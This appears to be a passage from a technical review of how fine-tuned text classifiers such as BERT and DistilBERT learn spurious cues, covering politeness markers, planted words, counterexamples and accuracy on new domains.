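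Requests with "could you" or "would you" score almost as high on average as those with "please" inside a sentence. The averages cannot separate the effects of markers that tend to occur together, so it is also unclear how much "please" adds when it follows "could you".

Aljanaideh, Fosler-Lussier and de Marneffe (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings for Enriching Linguistic Analyses on Politeness*, used BERT to take more of the context into account. They collected BERT's context-dependent vectors for each word and repeatedly split them into two clusters, choosing the split that left the least uncertainty about whether a request was polite. In their Wikipedia training data, which had equal numbers of polite and impolite requests, 81% of requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence were polite, compared with 31% of those with "please" at the start.

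One cluster for "please" held 52 requests, all polite, that typically began with a greeting or "I" and used "please" later. Another held 11 impolite requests that began with "please". A third held 20 requests, of which only 35% were polite, although "please" often appeared in the middle. Some of these were direct ("Would you please stop?"), while others opened curtly before asking something like "Could you please clarify this?" The position of "please" therefore seems to be a rough proxy for the tone of the whole request.

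These clusters are pure partly because the program used the labels to form them. The nearest cluster predicted the correct label for 83% of new requests matched to the polite "please" cluster and 67% of those matched to the cluster with "please" at the start. Across all words, it was correct 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Unlike a classifier that only counts words, a fine-tuned transformer can tell these uses of "please" apart, so it might learn to rely on the word in one construction and disregard it in another.

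### From Wikipedia to Stack Exchange

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained two support vector machines, a type of classifier that predates transformers, on each community and tested them on both. One used only the words in a request, and the other also used the markers, including their position. They also collected three new ratings for each request to estimate how well people would do.

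| Tested on | Method | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Words | 79.8% | 72.2% |
| Wikipedia | Words and markers | 83.8% | 75.4% |
| Stack Exchange | Words | 64.2% | 74.5% |
| Stack Exchange | Words and markers | 67.5% | 78.2% |

People scored 86.7% on Wikipedia and 80.9% on Stack Exchange.

When classifiers are compared on the same test data, as Koh and colleagues recommend, training the word-based classifier on the other site lowers accuracy by 10.2 points on Stack Exchange and 7.7 on Wikipedia. The difference looks much larger when each trained classifier is compared across the two sites. Accuracy falls from 79.8% to 64.2% when the classifier trained on Wikipedia is tested on Stack Exchange, but only from 74.5% to 72.2% in the other direction. Much of this difference arises because Stack Exchange requests are harder to classify, for people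 as well as for programs. Adding the markers raised accuracy by three to four points in every case, but the losses on the same test data grew to 10.7 and 8.4 points.

Fine-tuned BERT does better in both communities, but its accuracy also falls. Aljanaideh and colleagues trained several classifiers on Wikipedia requests and obtained these results:

| Classifier | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | Drop |
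|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 78.6% | 67.0% | 11.6 |
| 21 politeness features | 78.8% | 60.3% | 18.5 |
| Context clusters for all words | 84.1% | 63.1% | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 89.1% | 75.5% | 13.6 |

In this experiment, the 21 politeness features alone did worse on Stack Exchange than words in general, although markers might be expected to carry over well because "thank you" is polite everywhere while topics change. The context clusters improved accuracy on Wikipedia but also did worse than plain words on Stack Exchange. Aljanaideh and colleagues suggest that contextual features pick up peculiarities of the training domain. The Wikipedia test set had only about 435 requests, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but the drops from Wikipedia to Stack Exchange are much larger. The researchers did not train BERT on Stack Exchange, so these figures don't show how much of its 13.6-point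 drop comes from harder requests.

### Other languages and other readers

For *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) collected 500 requests in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Korean, Afrikaans and Hungarian. Three people rated each request. All the requests came from Wikipedia editors' pages, so the setting was much the same across languages.

To find each language's markers, Srinivasan and Choi machine-translated up to 5,000 other requests into English and used a program to match the words of each translation to the original. They counted words matched to "please" as that language's equivalent. Requests with such a word scored above average for politeness in every language except Spanish. The Spanish result may be due to a matching error, and the researchers call for caution. Research on each language is a safer source of markers, and *The FIX Benchmark* (2024) draws on it for word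 lists in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

After fine-tuning on 1,926 English requests, XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, reached 89.2% accuracy on English and averaged 80.8% on nine other languages, ranging from 66.8% for Russian to 86.8% for Hindi. In six of the nine, it was at least ten points less accurate than the estimate for human raters. The model evidently learned something about politeness that is not specific to English, but its accuracy in Russian was 14 points below the nine-language average.

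Srinivasan and Choi also gave such a model pairs of informal sentences and formal rewrites from a different collection, which bears on whether it responds to wording or to content. In English, the model gave both versions the same label in 81% of pairs, though it gave the formal version a higher probability of being polite in 68%. For example, it labelled both "why do they try to sound british ?" and its formal rewrite impolite. Srinivasan and Choi infer that politeness may depend on content as well as style. However, the pairs had no human politeness labels, so it is impossible to tell which changed labels were mistakes.

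The readers who supply the labels differ too. Aljanaideh (2026), in *Gender and Politeness Perception*, analysed 3,178 emails, each with five to seven ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Men's ratings averaged 3.33 and women's 3.30. The earth mover's distance between the two distributions, which is the average number of scale points one group's ratings would have to move to match the other's, was 0.09 overall. For emails containing the politeness strategies from the 2013 study, it ranged from 0.09 for positive words to 0.24 for direct questions.

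Men and women disagreed more about some informal and formal expressions. Men rated emails with "Thank goodness!" or "THANK YOU!!" as more polite than women did, while women gave higher ratings to phrases such as "To whom it may concern". Aljanaideh's method searches for clusters with high disagreement, so some of the differences it finds will be due to chance. But a separate check was consistent with this pattern, as formality scores from GPT-4 correlated more strongly with women's ratings (0.47) than with men's (0.40).

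If a company changed its mix of raters, the same email could therefore get a different label. This would be concept shift with no change in the emails themselves. Based on the figures, this risk seems greater for expressions such as "Thank goodness!" than for the standard markers.

### How fine-tuned BERT uses the markers

A marker can be informative without a model relying on it. In *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021) asked crowdworkers to highlight the words that made 500 texts seem polite, angry, joyful and so on. They compared the highlights with each word's importance to fine-tuned BERT, estimated with integrated gradients. This technique adds up how strongly a model's output responds to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank to the actual text.

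People highlighted words such as "thank" for politeness, but BERT gave them little weight. BERT gave high weight to "hi" and to words such as "scenes" and "disappointed", which people did not see as polite. "Scenes" probably comes from the film reviews among the 500 texts, but the politeness classifier had learned from requests. The finding may therefore reflect how BERT handles unfamiliar text more than what it learned about requests. People also agreed on only 28% of individual words, and the importance estimates are unreliable for rare words.

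Another BERT-based model does seem to respond to thanks. *Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts for Conversational Analysis in Daily Dialog Data* (2021) used it to score everyday conversations for politeness from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. Most utterances containing "Thank you" received markedly higher scores, and "Thank you, thank you, thanks again" got 4.62. According to *Conversational Analysis of Daily Dialog Data using Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts* (2022), the model's scores correlate at 0.66 with human judgements on its two source datasets. But utterances of thanks contain little besides the thanks, and nobody compared them with versions without the phrase.

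Hayati, Park and colleagues (2022) tried to make BERT use the words that people highlight. Their model, *StyLEx*, learns to predict the highlights and the label together. On the Stanford requests, its F1 score (a measure that combines precision with the share of each class that the classifier finds) was 65.8, slightly below the 68.0 of ordinary fine-tuned BERT. On emails from the energy company Enron, StyLEx scored 74.2 and ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 71.5.

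The Enron results don't establish that attention to markers helps a classifier in a new domain, because the Enron labels came from another classifier. *Politeness Transfer* (2020), which introduced the dataset, counted sentences as polite if that classifier scored them above 90%. If that classifier relied heavily on "please", any model that did the same would look more accurate. Such reliance may also explain why both models scored higher on the unfamiliar emails than on the requests they were trained for.

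Attention to politeness markers can mislead a model. Human raters gave a request beginning "please put them all back" a score of −0.38, close to the average for requests that start with "please". Ordinary BERT correctly labelled it impolite, while StyLEx took "please" as a polite cue and labelled it polite. This is a single example, but the researchers report that most of StyLEx's errors on politeness were mildly impolite sentences that it labelled polite.

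### Markers in complaints

Politeness markers could be evidence for or against the label "complaint". *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras, 2019) draws on linguistic research in which complaining threatens the other party's self-image, or "face". Writers who want a refund or a repair often soften the threat with "please", "sorry" or "could you". Complaints to a company might therefore contain many politeness markers, contrary to the pattern at the invented help desk.

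Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues labelled 1,971 tweets to customer-service accounts, of which 1,232 were complaints. They added 1,478 randomly chosen tweets to see which words correlated with complaints. "Thank" correlated with non-complaints, but at only 0.067. "Not" had the strongest correlation with complaints, at 0.154, followed closely by "still" and "working".

In the help-desk example, the correlation between "please" and non-complaints is 0.52, nearly eight times as strong as the one for "thank" on Twitter. The comparison is rough, because the words differ and the researchers measured each word's share of a tweet rather than whether it occurred. Still, it suggests that the example exaggerates how informative a single marker is in real mail. A company with unusual customers or an odd way of archiving messages could have a much stronger correlation than the one on Twitter.

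*Complaint Identification in Social Media with Transformer Networks* (2020) later used fine-tuned transformers on the same task and improved on the earlier F1 score by 8.0%. An overall score cannot show whether the models misclassified polite complaints more often than blunt ones.

### Predictions from stop words

Words that each carry little information can be informative together. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, tested this with stop words, which are very common words such as "and", "of" and "the". They removed all other words from each text and shuffled the rest, which eliminated both the content and the word order.

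The simplest classifier compares how often each stop word occurs in the two classes. Suppose that "was" makes up 4% of the stop words in positive reviews and 5% in negative ones. Each "was" then adds log(0.04/0.05), or about −0.22, to a review's score, and the classifier predicts "positive" if the total over all the review's stop words is above zero. The classifier was right 58% to 70% of the time on six datasets, where guessing would give 50%. BERT fine-tuned on the shuffled stop words reached 58% to 77%. Its best result was on Yelp reviews, where BERT with the full text scored 97.6%.

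Liusie and colleagues go too far in regarding any such correlation as spurious, because standard stop-word lists, including the one they used, contain "no" and "not". Negation can decide the sentiment of a review, as Eisenstein's example of "not delicious" shows. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from relevant words, though it is hard to use a negation properly without the word it applies to.

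BERT models fine-tuned on complete IMDb film reviews, then given only shuffled stop words, correctly classified 57.7% of IMDb reviews, 53.7% of reviews from another site and 50.0% of tweets labelled for emotion. A transformer without pre-training scored 60.0%, 57.3% and 50.5%.

These inputs are unnatural, so Liusie and colleagues also examined predictions on complete tweets. They ranked the tweets by how closely their stop words resembled those of positive IMDb reviews. The transformer without pre-training tended to call higher-ranked tweets positive, even where the true labels did not follow the ranking. BERT had only a slight tendency to do so. Both models had access to the stop words, but BERT relied on them less, perhaps because pre-training had made sentiment easier to extract from the rest of the text. Likewise, a correlation between "thank" and non-complaints would not by itself show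 that a fine-tuned transformer uses the word.

### Politeness markers in DistilBERT

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of politeness markers in DistilBERT. The closest studies use BERT and politeness labels, for which the markers are legitimate evidence. It is therefore unknown how often a DistilBERT complaint classifier would change its prediction if a customer added "please", or whether it would do so more often than BERT.

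The Stanford results suggest that such an experiment should vary "please" and the construction around it separately. One could compare "Could you please send a replacement?" with "Could you send a replacement?", and "Please send a replacement." with "Send a replacement." If "please" moved the classifier towards "complaint" in commands and away from it in questions, the average effect across both comparisons could be near zero even though the model relied on the word.

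## Experiments that manipulate the cue in the training data

In ordinary mail, "please" appears alongside other features of the message and its writer, so it is hard to tell which of these a classifier has learned from. Researchers can get around this by controlling how often a word appears with one label, either by inserting the word into existing texts or by filtering the texts that contain it. After training, they test the classifier on texts in which the word appears with a different label. The words are usually not politeness markers, but some are just as irrelevant to the label.

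### "So" in film reviews

The "so," in BiasedSST is perhaps the closest published analogue to a politeness marker. BiasedSST, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, comes from Michel's *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021). In the training data, Michel put "so," in front of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones. This changes "i hated this movie" to "so, i hated this movie" without altering the sentiment. In the test data, half the sentences of each class begin with "so,", which makes all four groups (positive or negative, with or without "so,") large enough to measure. Michel computed average accuracy by weighting the groups to match their proportions in training.

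| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.09% | 2.15% |
| Training that uses the group labels | 77.91% | 67.71% |

A rule that checked only for "so," would score 95% on average and 0% in the worst group. Judging by average and worst-group accuracy, ordinary training produced a classifier very close to that rule. The second method, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, made the classifier far less dependent on "so," but lowered average accuracy by 17 points. Without the cue, then, this classifier judged sentiment correctly only about 78% of the time, which may be why ordinary training produced one that relied on the cue.

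The classifier was a one-layer BiLSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions, not a pre-trained transformer. DistilBERT is much better at sentiment, so the cue "so," would give it only a small advantage, and its worst-group accuracy might be well above 2%. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, report the same figures for ordinary training but describe "so," as correlated with positive reviews. The two descriptions conflict, but the direction should matter little to the result.

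### "Honestly" in reviews and emotional texts

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted a similar word, "honestly", in training data for BERT. They deleted every "honestly" from a set of Yelp reviews, then inserted the word at the start of a random sentence in some of them. The share of reviews given the word rose with the star rating, from 0% of one-star reviews to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of five-star reviews. In Go Emotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion, the share rose from 0% for neutral texts to 33% for amusement, 67% for joy and 100% for excitement. One test set followed the same pattern and another reversed it. In a second version, the inserted phrase came from a list of 15, including "to be honest" and "frankly speaking".

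| Data | Planted cue | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | "Honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| Yelp | 15 phrases | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| Go Emotions | "Honestly" | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Go Emotions | 15 phrases | 91.0% | 50.2% |

When "honestly" was reversed on the emotion data, BERT scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four labels. The gaps somewhat overstate the loss of accuracy, because the cue raises accuracy on the first test set and lowers it on the second. Spreading the cue over 15 phrases narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. This matters for politeness because customers also have many ways of saying "please".

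Zhou and colleagues then weakened the cue by multiplying every insertion rate by 0.8. They measured its influence with SHAP, a technique that divides a prediction among the words of the input. The contribution of "honestly" to BERT's five-star score fell from 1.58 to 0.53. The drop is large for such a small change, possibly because reviews without "honestly" could now have five stars, which never happened at full strength. Reviews with the word were as likely to have each rating as before, since all the rates shrank by the same factor. Experiments with a perfect cue may therefore exaggerate how much a model would rely on a slightly weaker one.

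Larger models were not consistently more robust. On Yelp, reversing the pattern lowered the macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each class) by 31 points for BERT. The drop was 4 points for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 56 for Llama 2 with 13 billion, and 10 for Llama 3 with 8 billion.

### Removing counterexamples

When "honestly" was planted at full strength, it appeared in every excited text BERT was trained on and in no neutral one. Real data usually includes some counterexamples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested how much they matter.

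Tu and colleagues studied word overlap, the cue in the earlier example of the lawyer and the judge. In MultiNLI, when all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, the second usually follows from the first, but 727 of the 393,000 training pairs are exceptions. QQP consists of 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and two questions made up of the same words usually mean the same thing, with 247 exceptions. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on each dataset and tested them on pairs that break its pattern. The test pairs for MultiNLI came from HANS, a set of sentences generated from templates, and those for QQP came from PAWS, which includes pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" exchanged.

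| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pre-training raised accuracy on HANS from chance to between 62.5% and 77.1%, but it made little difference on PAWS.

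To find out where the gain on HANS came from, Tu and colleagues ranked the MultiNLI pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first by their overlap. They removed these pairs, starting with those with the most overlap, and fine-tuned the models again. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more pairs, and once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pre-trained models were near chance, no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. So pre-training had let the models learn from a small number of exceptions, but had not made them immune to the cue. Since 6.4% of the data is about 25,000 pairs, the models had probably learned from pairs with partial overlap as well as from the 727 complete exceptions.

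The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2 in HANS) and have a more complex structure. The 247 exceptions in QQP may have been too few. Lovering and colleagues likewise found that a model needs more counterexamples when the intended feature is harder to extract.

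BERT-base reached its best accuracy on ordinary test data after about three passes over the training set, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes and obtained accuracy on HANS nearly nine points higher than the 53.8% earlier researchers had reported for the same model. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned much from the counterexamples. Training on related datasets at the same time also helped, mainly because it made the models generalise better from the counterexamples.

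The help desk's 100 polite complaints are fewer than the 727 pairs out of 393,000, but they make up a much larger share of the data. The MultiNLI and QQP experiments don't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number, so they don't show whether 100 would be enough.

### Neighbours of a cue word

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined how fine-tuning changes the representation of a cue word. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. They also filtered a collection of online comments so that "people" appeared only in toxic ones. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base.

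The researchers gave the model single words before and after fine-tuning and compared the resulting vectors. A word's nearest neighbours are those whose vectors point in the most similar direction. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "online". Afterwards they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted". The neighbours of "book" changed from words such as "library" to words such as "perfect" and "remarkable", and those of "people" changed from "women" and "citizens" to insults.

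Chew and colleagues summarise this movement in a spurious score:

score = (1/K) Σ |f*(nᵢ before) − f*(nᵢ after)|

Here nᵢ is the word's i-th nearest neighbour, K is 100, and f* is the probability of the positive (or toxic) class given by a reference classifier trained on data without the planted cue. Suppose the reference classifier gives "music" a 55% probability of being positive and "flawed" 3%. If "flawed" replaces "music" in the list, that position counts as 52 points in the average.

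Their remedy is a group of methods called NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language", which limit how far fine-tuning can move the model from its pre-trained state. One version adds a penalty for changes in the output vectors,

Σ cosine distance(current vector of token m, original vector of token m)

and another penalises changes in the parameters, Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)². The simplest version freezes the pre-trained network and trains only the classification head. A fourth also freezes it but adds trainable vectors to the input, a technique known as prompt-tuning.

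| Training | "Film" (not a cue) | "Movie" | "People" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with planted cues | 0.03 | 67.4 | 28.72 |
| Penalty on output vectors, with planted cues | 0.01 | 2.28 | 1.91 |
| Penalty on parameters, with planted cues | 0.01 | 4.83 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary, without planted cues | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.79 |

The frozen versions score zero by construction. Chew and colleagues report that NFL also raised accuracy on data without the planted association almost to the level on data with it, and that results were similar with weaker associations.

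The neighbourhood analysis is better at measuring reliance on a spurious word than at explaining it. The classification head uses the network's final vectors, so if a model treats "movie" as a sign of a bad review, its vector for "movie" should resemble those of other negative words. The results with NFL are stronger evidence that moving the vectors contributes to the reliance, since preventing the movement reduced it. The score also needs a reference classifier trained on unbiased data, which a company with a biased archive would lack.

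DistilBERT is fine-tuned in the same way as RoBERTa, so "please" should drift towards words typical of non-complaints if the association is strong enough. But freezing or penalising the network can reduce accuracy when the task requires new representations, and NFL's effect on DistilBERT's accuracy is unknown.

### A date in every text

*LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tests an even simpler cue, a single date. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the pre-trained weights and training small additional matrices alongside them. Their rank determines how many new numbers are learned. Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted a date at a random place in every training text of one class and in none of the other. They then put a date in all 25,000 test reviews and counted the predictions for each class.

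| Training data | Assigned to class 0 | Assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted date | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The date determined almost every prediction, even though the model also had the rest of the review. A model can evidently learn to rely on one token over the rest of a text. But the date predicted the label perfectly in training, which is the most favourable case for learning a cue.

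The same pattern appeared when the cue was a country name or an HTML tag, and whether it was at the beginning or end of the text. Mateos Salles and colleagues tested five models, from an embedding model with 22 million parameters to Llama 3 with 8 billion. Neither larger models nor longer training solved the problem.

The effect of LoRA's rank depended on how prominent the cue was. A higher rank widened the gap between accuracy on test texts with the cue and accuracy on clean ones when a single token was planted, but generally narrowed it when planted tokens made up 10% of each altered text. Adding trainable parameters can therefore increase or reduce reliance on a cue, which is similar to the results of the experiments on model size.

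DistilBERT is within the range of sizes tested. However, ordinary fine-tuning changes all its weights, so the findings about rank don't apply to it directly.

### Rare names and attention heads

Even a rare cue can have a large effect. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2 to label the reviews. One name occurred only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. In the main experiment, about 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (0.3%) contained a planted name. They tested the model by putting different names into the same reviews.

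| Test reviews | With the "positive" name | With the original name | With the "negative" name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78% | 84.09% | 54.30% |
| Negative | 33.43% | 69.91% | 87.41% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. The drop was 11 points when the names occurred in 0.1% of the training reviews and 72 points when they occurred in 1%. A name that went with its usual label in only 80% of cases still lowered accuracy by at least 4 points.

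So pre-trained models can learn a cue from a very small share of the data, just as they can from a small share of counterexamples. But an actor's name is more distinctive than "please", which customers use in many kinds of sentence.

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 processes the names. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. To find the parts responsible, the researchers used path patching:

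1. Run the model on a review that contains the planted name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length, and store the output of each component.
3. Run the first review again, but replace one component's output with the stored one.
4. Measure the change in the difference between the scores of the two labels.

They repeated this for each component. Three heads in the last layers influenced the prediction most, and one of them had much more influence than the other two. These heads paid more attention to a planted name than to a random one, and their output favoured the label that went with the name. They depended mainly on the feed-forward network in the first layer, which seems to retrieve information about the name.

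To test this account, Eshuijs and colleagues transferred only these activations from reviews with the "negative" name to reviews with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect in positive reviews and 69% in negative ones. The heads and the first layer therefore account for much of the effect, but a good part comes from elsewhere.

Head-based token attribution (HTA), the detection method they built on this result, divides a head's contribution to a label among the tokens of the input. The contribution of any vector z comes from the formula

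LD(z) = z · (W[A] − W[B])

where W[A] and W[B] are the weights that turn GPT-2's final vector into scores for the two label tokens. If a head gets most of its contribution from a word that should not affect the label, the word is probably a spurious cue. Eshuijs and colleagues report that switching off the heads involved greatly reduced the effect of the names while changing the model's other behaviour little.

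One could in principle adapt the method to DistilBERT by using the weights of its classification head in the formula. The mechanism may not carry over, however, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and predicts the label at the last token, while every token in DistilBERT can use information from the whole text. DistilBERT also has half as many layers.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

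A fine-tuned DistilBERT is a discriminative classifier, so it estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier instead estimates p(x|y), the probability of the text given each label, and chooses the label with the highest p(x|y)p(y). In *Generative vs Discriminative*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found that generative text classifiers are more prone to rely on spurious cues than discriminative ones. Some researchers, mostly working with images, have argued that they are less prone to do so.

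The help desk example shows why this might happen. A simple generative classifier that treats words as independent would multiply the odds of a complaint by 0.10/0.60, or one-sixth, whenever a message contained "please", even if the rest of the message was clearly a complaint. A discriminative classifier can learn to give the word no weight if the other words are enough to identify complaints.

Kasa and colleagues used writing style as the cue. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite film-review sentences in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. In the strongest version, 90% of positive sentences were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. After training on this data, BERT's worst-group accuracy was about 27%, while that of a generative classifier based on GPT-2 was near zero. The GPT-2 classifier also did worse than BERT at every weaker setting.

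Both models have a reported overall accuracy of about 90%. This presumably refers to texts with the same pattern as the training data, where predicting from style alone would give 90% accuracy. It can't refer to test data with randomly assigned styles, because a model that fails completely on one of four equal groups can score at most 75%.

BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than the type of classifier, so Kasa and colleagues also compared two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data. The discriminative network again had the higher worst-group accuracy. They ran their language experiments with a single random seed, so the exact figures for BERT and GPT-2 are less certain than the overall pattern. A generative classifier would not be a safe replacement for DistilBERT, but BERT's 27% shows that a discriminative classifier can also fail badly when the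 cue is strong.

### Feature strength

Informal experiments with the language model Qwen3-1.7B tested which of two features a model learns when they coincide perfectly in the training data. In one experiment, all the Spanish passages were code and all the English ones were prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the fine-tuned model separated the passages by language, not by type of text.

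The experiments compared 37 features in pairs and gave each a "feature strength", similar to a chess rating. The difference between two strengths correctly predicted which feature the model would follow in 92% of pairs. Language was among the strongest features, and whether a passage contained a lie was among the weakest. If DistilBERT behaves similarly, "please" could be a weak cue when paired with one feature and a strong cue when paired with another. The ratings can't be applied to DistilBERT, because they varied with the training method and the data consisted of AI-generated passages.

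### Limits of planted cues

None of these experiments fine-tuned DistilBERT on a planted cue, so the results for BERT are the best guide. DistilBERT would probably learn to rely on a word such as "honestly" about as readily as BERT in sentiment classification, where the two perform almost equally well. It would probably do worse than BERT on tasks that depend on the relation between two sentences, because it is well behind BERT on RTE and the smaller models that Tu and colleagues tested gained less on HANS.

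The results are harder to apply to natural cues because most planted associations are very strong. With equal classes, the correlation between "so," and the label in BiasedSST is 0.90, compared with 0.067 for "thank" in the customer-service tweets. Models generally relied less on a cue as researchers weakened its association with the label, so a model might barely respond to a cue as weak as "thank".

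Unlike a single planted word, natural cues also come in groups whose members can substitute for one another. Suppose that five politeness markers each agree with the label in 60% of messages, independently of one another within each class. A classifier that follows the majority of the five will be right 68% of the time. Removing one marker from the data lowers this only to 65%, so the experiment would make politeness look almost irrelevant.

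Because Michel inserted "so," based only on the label, a drop in accuracy can be attributed to that word. This control is the main strength of planting, but it also limits what the experiment can show about words that occur naturally. Customers use "please" when they want something done, and those who use it may also describe the problem more mildly or at greater length. A classifier trained on real mail could respond to "please" partly because the word helps to identify a request, which may be relevant to how the message should be filed. Planting the word at random would remove that connection and leave only the spurious one.

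## Accuracy on new domains and in released classifiers

Planted cues show what a classifier can learn from a word under conditions the researchers chose, but not how much accuracy it loses between two ordinary sources of text, which differ in many ways at once. To measure that loss, researchers fine-tune a model on one collection and test it on a related one. Several of these experiments included DistilBERT. There is also some evidence about a classifier in actual use, a fine-tuned version of DistilBERT that people have downloaded millions of times.

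### Restaurants, letters and newspapers

Hendrycks and colleagues compared thirteen models on seven datasets, from a classifier that only counts words to RoBERTa. One dataset consists of Yelp restaurant reviews labelled positive or negative, which they divided by cuisine. These are DistilBERT's accuracies:

| Training reviews | Tested on American | Tested on Chinese | Tested on Italian | Tested on Japanese |
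|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 90.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| Chinese | 90.6% | 90.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Italian | 90.4% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| Japanese | 91.2% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% |

Comparing scores down a column is more informative than comparing them along a row, because the test reviews stay the same. Along the first row, the classifier seems to improve by about two points when tested on cuisines other than American. Down the columns, it scored half a point higher on average when trained on a different cuisine from the one tested, which is probably chance. Every score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 test reviews, too few for a one-point difference to mean much. The classifier that only counts words scored 2.5 points lower on average when trained on a different cuisine.

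The results for natural language inference were less favourable. After fine-tuning on transcribed telephone conversations, DistilBERT scored 77.5% on other telephone conversations, 76.0% on face-to-face conversations and 75.6% on letters, while BERT scored 81.4%, 80.8% and 82.3%. DistilBERT's deficit therefore grew from 3.9 points on telephone conversations to 6.7 on letters. The letters don't seem to be harder in general, since BERT scored slightly higher on them than on telephone conversations.

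In the third task, the models answered questions about news articles from CNN or the Daily Mail, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Trained on | Tested on | DistilBERT | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | CNN | 45.0% | 53.2% |
| CNN | Daily Mail | 34.8% | 46.7% |
| Daily Mail | Daily Mail | 36.7% | 48.2% |
| Daily Mail | CNN | 43.9% | 51.8% |

After training on CNN questions, DistilBERT scored 10.2 points lower on Daily Mail questions than on CNN questions. After training on Daily Mail questions, it scored 7.2 points higher on CNN questions than on Daily Mail questions. Hendrycks and colleagues infer that the Daily Mail questions are harder. The table supports this, because DistilBERT scored 8.3 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN even when the training and test questions came from the same newspaper. Training on the other newspaper lowered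 its score by only 1.9 points on the Daily Mail questions and 1.1 points on the CNN questions.

The same comparison weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite DistilBERT's results as evidence that distillation can reduce robustness, and its drop of 10.2 points is larger than BERT's 6.6. But on identical questions, BERT lost 1.5 and 1.4 points by training on the other newspaper, about as much as DistilBERT. DistilBERT differs from BERT in doing especially badly on Daily Mail questions, even after training on them. It could also do especially badly on letters after training on them, but checking this would require a model trained on letters.

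Accuracy fell more when the training and test texts differed more. BERT trained on short film reviews by professionals scored 87.5% on long reviews by amateurs, compared with 91.8% when trained on amateur reviews. An older LSTM network without BERT's pre-training lost 11.9 points in the same comparison. BERT also performed poorly at predicting star ratings for music after training on reviews of baby clothes.

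### Confidence on unfamiliar text

A company could try to limit the damage from unfamiliar messages by sending them to a person when the classifier is unsure. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this idea on classifiers fine-tuned on film reviews. The researchers gave these classifiers texts from five other sources, such as newsgroup posts and image captions, and treated a low probability for the predicted label as a sign of unfamiliar text.

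When the confidence threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts, DistilBERT also raised a false alarm on 42.5% of ordinary film reviews, and BERT on 33.0%. The probability that a random unfamiliar text got lower confidence than a random review was 83.1% for DistilBERT and 88.1% for BERT. RoBERTa did well on this second measure (88.7%) but had a false-alarm rate of 43.0%, so a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar text better. The word-counting classifier was nearly useless, with a false-alarm rate of 88.4%.

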